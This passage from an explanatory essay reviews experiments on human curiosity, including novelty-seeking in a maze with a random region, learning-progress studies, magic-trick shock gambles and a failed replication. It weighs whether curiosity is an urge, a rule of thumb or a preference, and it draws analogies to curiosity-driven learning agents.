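Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to people's clicks to find out what attracted them to the random region. Three of the models, which differed only in their curiosity bonus, estimated future money and future bonus separately, much as an agent with two value heads does, and then added the estimates with adjustable weights. The fourth had no bonus and explored because its initial estimates of future money were optimistic.

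| Bonus | Definition | What happens in the random region |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log of the share of all visits that went to this image | Stays high while visits are spread over many images |
| Surprise | −log of the probability of this image after the last image and click | Settles at log 50, or about 3.9 |
| Information gain | Kullback–Leibler divergence between beliefs before and after the click | Falls to zero |

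Unlike the 1/√n bonus, this novelty bonus doesn't necessarily fade as visits add up. Suppose a person spends 40% of their clicks in the random region, spread evenly over its fifty images. Each image then accounts for 0.8% of visits and has a novelty of 4.8, while an image on the path with 8% of visits has a novelty of 2.5. If the person keeps dividing their time the same way, these values are the same after 10,000 clicks as after 1,000. An agent with this bonus can therefore stay distracted indefinitely. An agent that seeks surprise can too, so we can't distinguish the two by persistence alone.

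The novelty model best predicted the clicks of most participants, both overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second. When fitted to two-thirds of the participants and tested on the rest, the novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study by the same group, also favoured novelty, in an environment without a random region.

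The comparison supports novelty only relative to the other candidates. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a way to summarise the data that may not match what people think. The model also doesn't explain why expecting more money prolongs exploration, because the researchers let the weights of money and bonus differ between the three groups.

### When people follow learning progress

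Other experiments suggest that people have some protection against noise. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence that people track their own progress when they choose freely among several learning activities. People who track their progress should give up on activities they can't learn, as an agent with a learning-progress bonus would.

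Related studies found that novelty matters too. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning quickly there. When they moved on, both novelty and the progress they expected to make influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found both influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen guessing game.

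These results seem to conflict with those from the maze, where a bonus that fades with learning fitted people's choices less well. But participants in the maze were looking for a reward they had not yet found, while the learning studies had no better prize hidden elsewhere. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) offers a way to reconcile the results. If people are most likely to need the things they often meet, they should be most curious about things they know moderately well, which resembles following learning progress. If past encounters don't predict what they will need, they should prefer whatever is newest. Any better goal in the maze would have been somewhere they had never reached, so novelty was a sensible guide there.

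A stronger test of this explanation would have the same people do one task both with and without a hidden reward. If the explanation is right, they should follow learning progress when there is no hidden reward and be drawn to the random region when there is one.

### An urge, a rule of thumb or a preference

*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* summarises Loewenstein's 1994 theory that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Lau and colleagues compare curiosity with hunger. In their account, a puzzle can trigger a strong urge for the answer, whatever it is worth, just as the sight of food can make a person want to eat.

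The insect study fits this account, since people uncovered fewer pictures after thinking about the consequences. The sound button study fits it too. After a few clicks, people had heard both sounds and could learn only which one a button would play, yet those with mostly uncertain buttons went on to click about 39 of them. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports that more uncertain lotteries make people more curious but less happy, as expected if curiosity is an unpleasant state that people want to end. Lau and colleagues doubt that curiosity has to be unpleasant, and argue that the attraction of the answer is enough.

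Even if curiosity is an urge, it does not override everything else. In the magic-trick experiments, people refused more gambles as the risk of a shock rose. In the first group, with curiosity and food trials combined, a one-unit increase in risk on the model's scale discouraged gambling slightly more than a one-unit increase in the rating encouraged it.

A stronger claim, that unsatisfied curiosity also makes people want unrelated rewards, failed a large test. The original experiment, with about 200 people, found that curious participants were more likely to choose a luxurious gym over a normal one. In *Data Replicada #4*, Joe and Leif (2020) noticed that the original instructions told the curious group to choose in an exploratory state of mind. They repeated the experiment with 3,007 people and found the effect only when they kept those instructions. More people dropped out of the curious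 group than the control group, which weakens the test somewhat. The test also leaves open whether curiosity can be a strong urge for the missing answer itself.

A second explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb that usually works, such as trying whatever is new. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, found that people prefer new options even when novelty is unrelated to the outcome. They suggest that the brain uses novelty as a quick estimate of how uncertain an option is. This explanation fits the maze best. People who had found only 2 francs had reason to keep trying new places, and the same habit could explain why some people in the 4-franc group did so without any reason. It fits the sound buttons less well, since the two possible sounds were soon familiar.

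People may also value knowledge for its own sake. Sharot and Sunstein argued in 2020 that people judge information by how useful it is, how it will make them feel and how much it adds to their understanding of the world. On this view, a person who risks a shock to learn how a trick works accepts the risk in exchange for knowledge, which a count of only shocks and money leaves out. The magic-trick results fit this account well, because people were more willing to risk a shock when they wanted the answer more, and less willing when a shock was more likely.

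The insect study seems to count against a stable preference, because people who thought about their feelings beforehand chose differently. But the question directed their attention to feelings and away from anything else they might value about knowing, so their choice isn't necessarily closer to what they really want. Feeling worse afterwards doesn't prove that the choice was a mistake either, because a person can be glad to know bad news. A preference and an urge both predict that more curious people will take more risks, so asking people later whether they would choose the same again would better separate the two.

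### Small stakes and ordinary life

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Lau and colleagues set the shock to be uncomfortable but not painful, and nobody received one at the end. Most participants did expect it, with 89% of those asked rating their expectation at 3 or more out of 5. In the maze, someone who had found the 2-franc goal could have earned at most 8 francs more by finding the 4-franc goal in every later round, and extra clicks took only time. The experiments don't show whether people would still follow their curiosity if they risked a serious injury or a month's pay.

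There is also little evidence here about lasting wellbeing. Mood dropped right after the task with the sound buttons, but the drop might not have lasted. Lau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which intellectual curiosity predicts academic performance even after accounting for intelligence, and studies that link curiosity to other good outcomes over the life span. These are correlations with how curious people are in general, so they don't show that curiosity causes the good outcomes. A person may also benefit from being curious overall but regret some of the things they chose to find out.

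Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random region of their maze to endless scrolling on social media, where each swipe brings up a new video although the user has better things to do. The comparison is plausible, but a social media service selects videos to hold the user's attention, whereas the images in the maze appeared at random. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the scrolling comes from novelty and how much from how the videos are selected.
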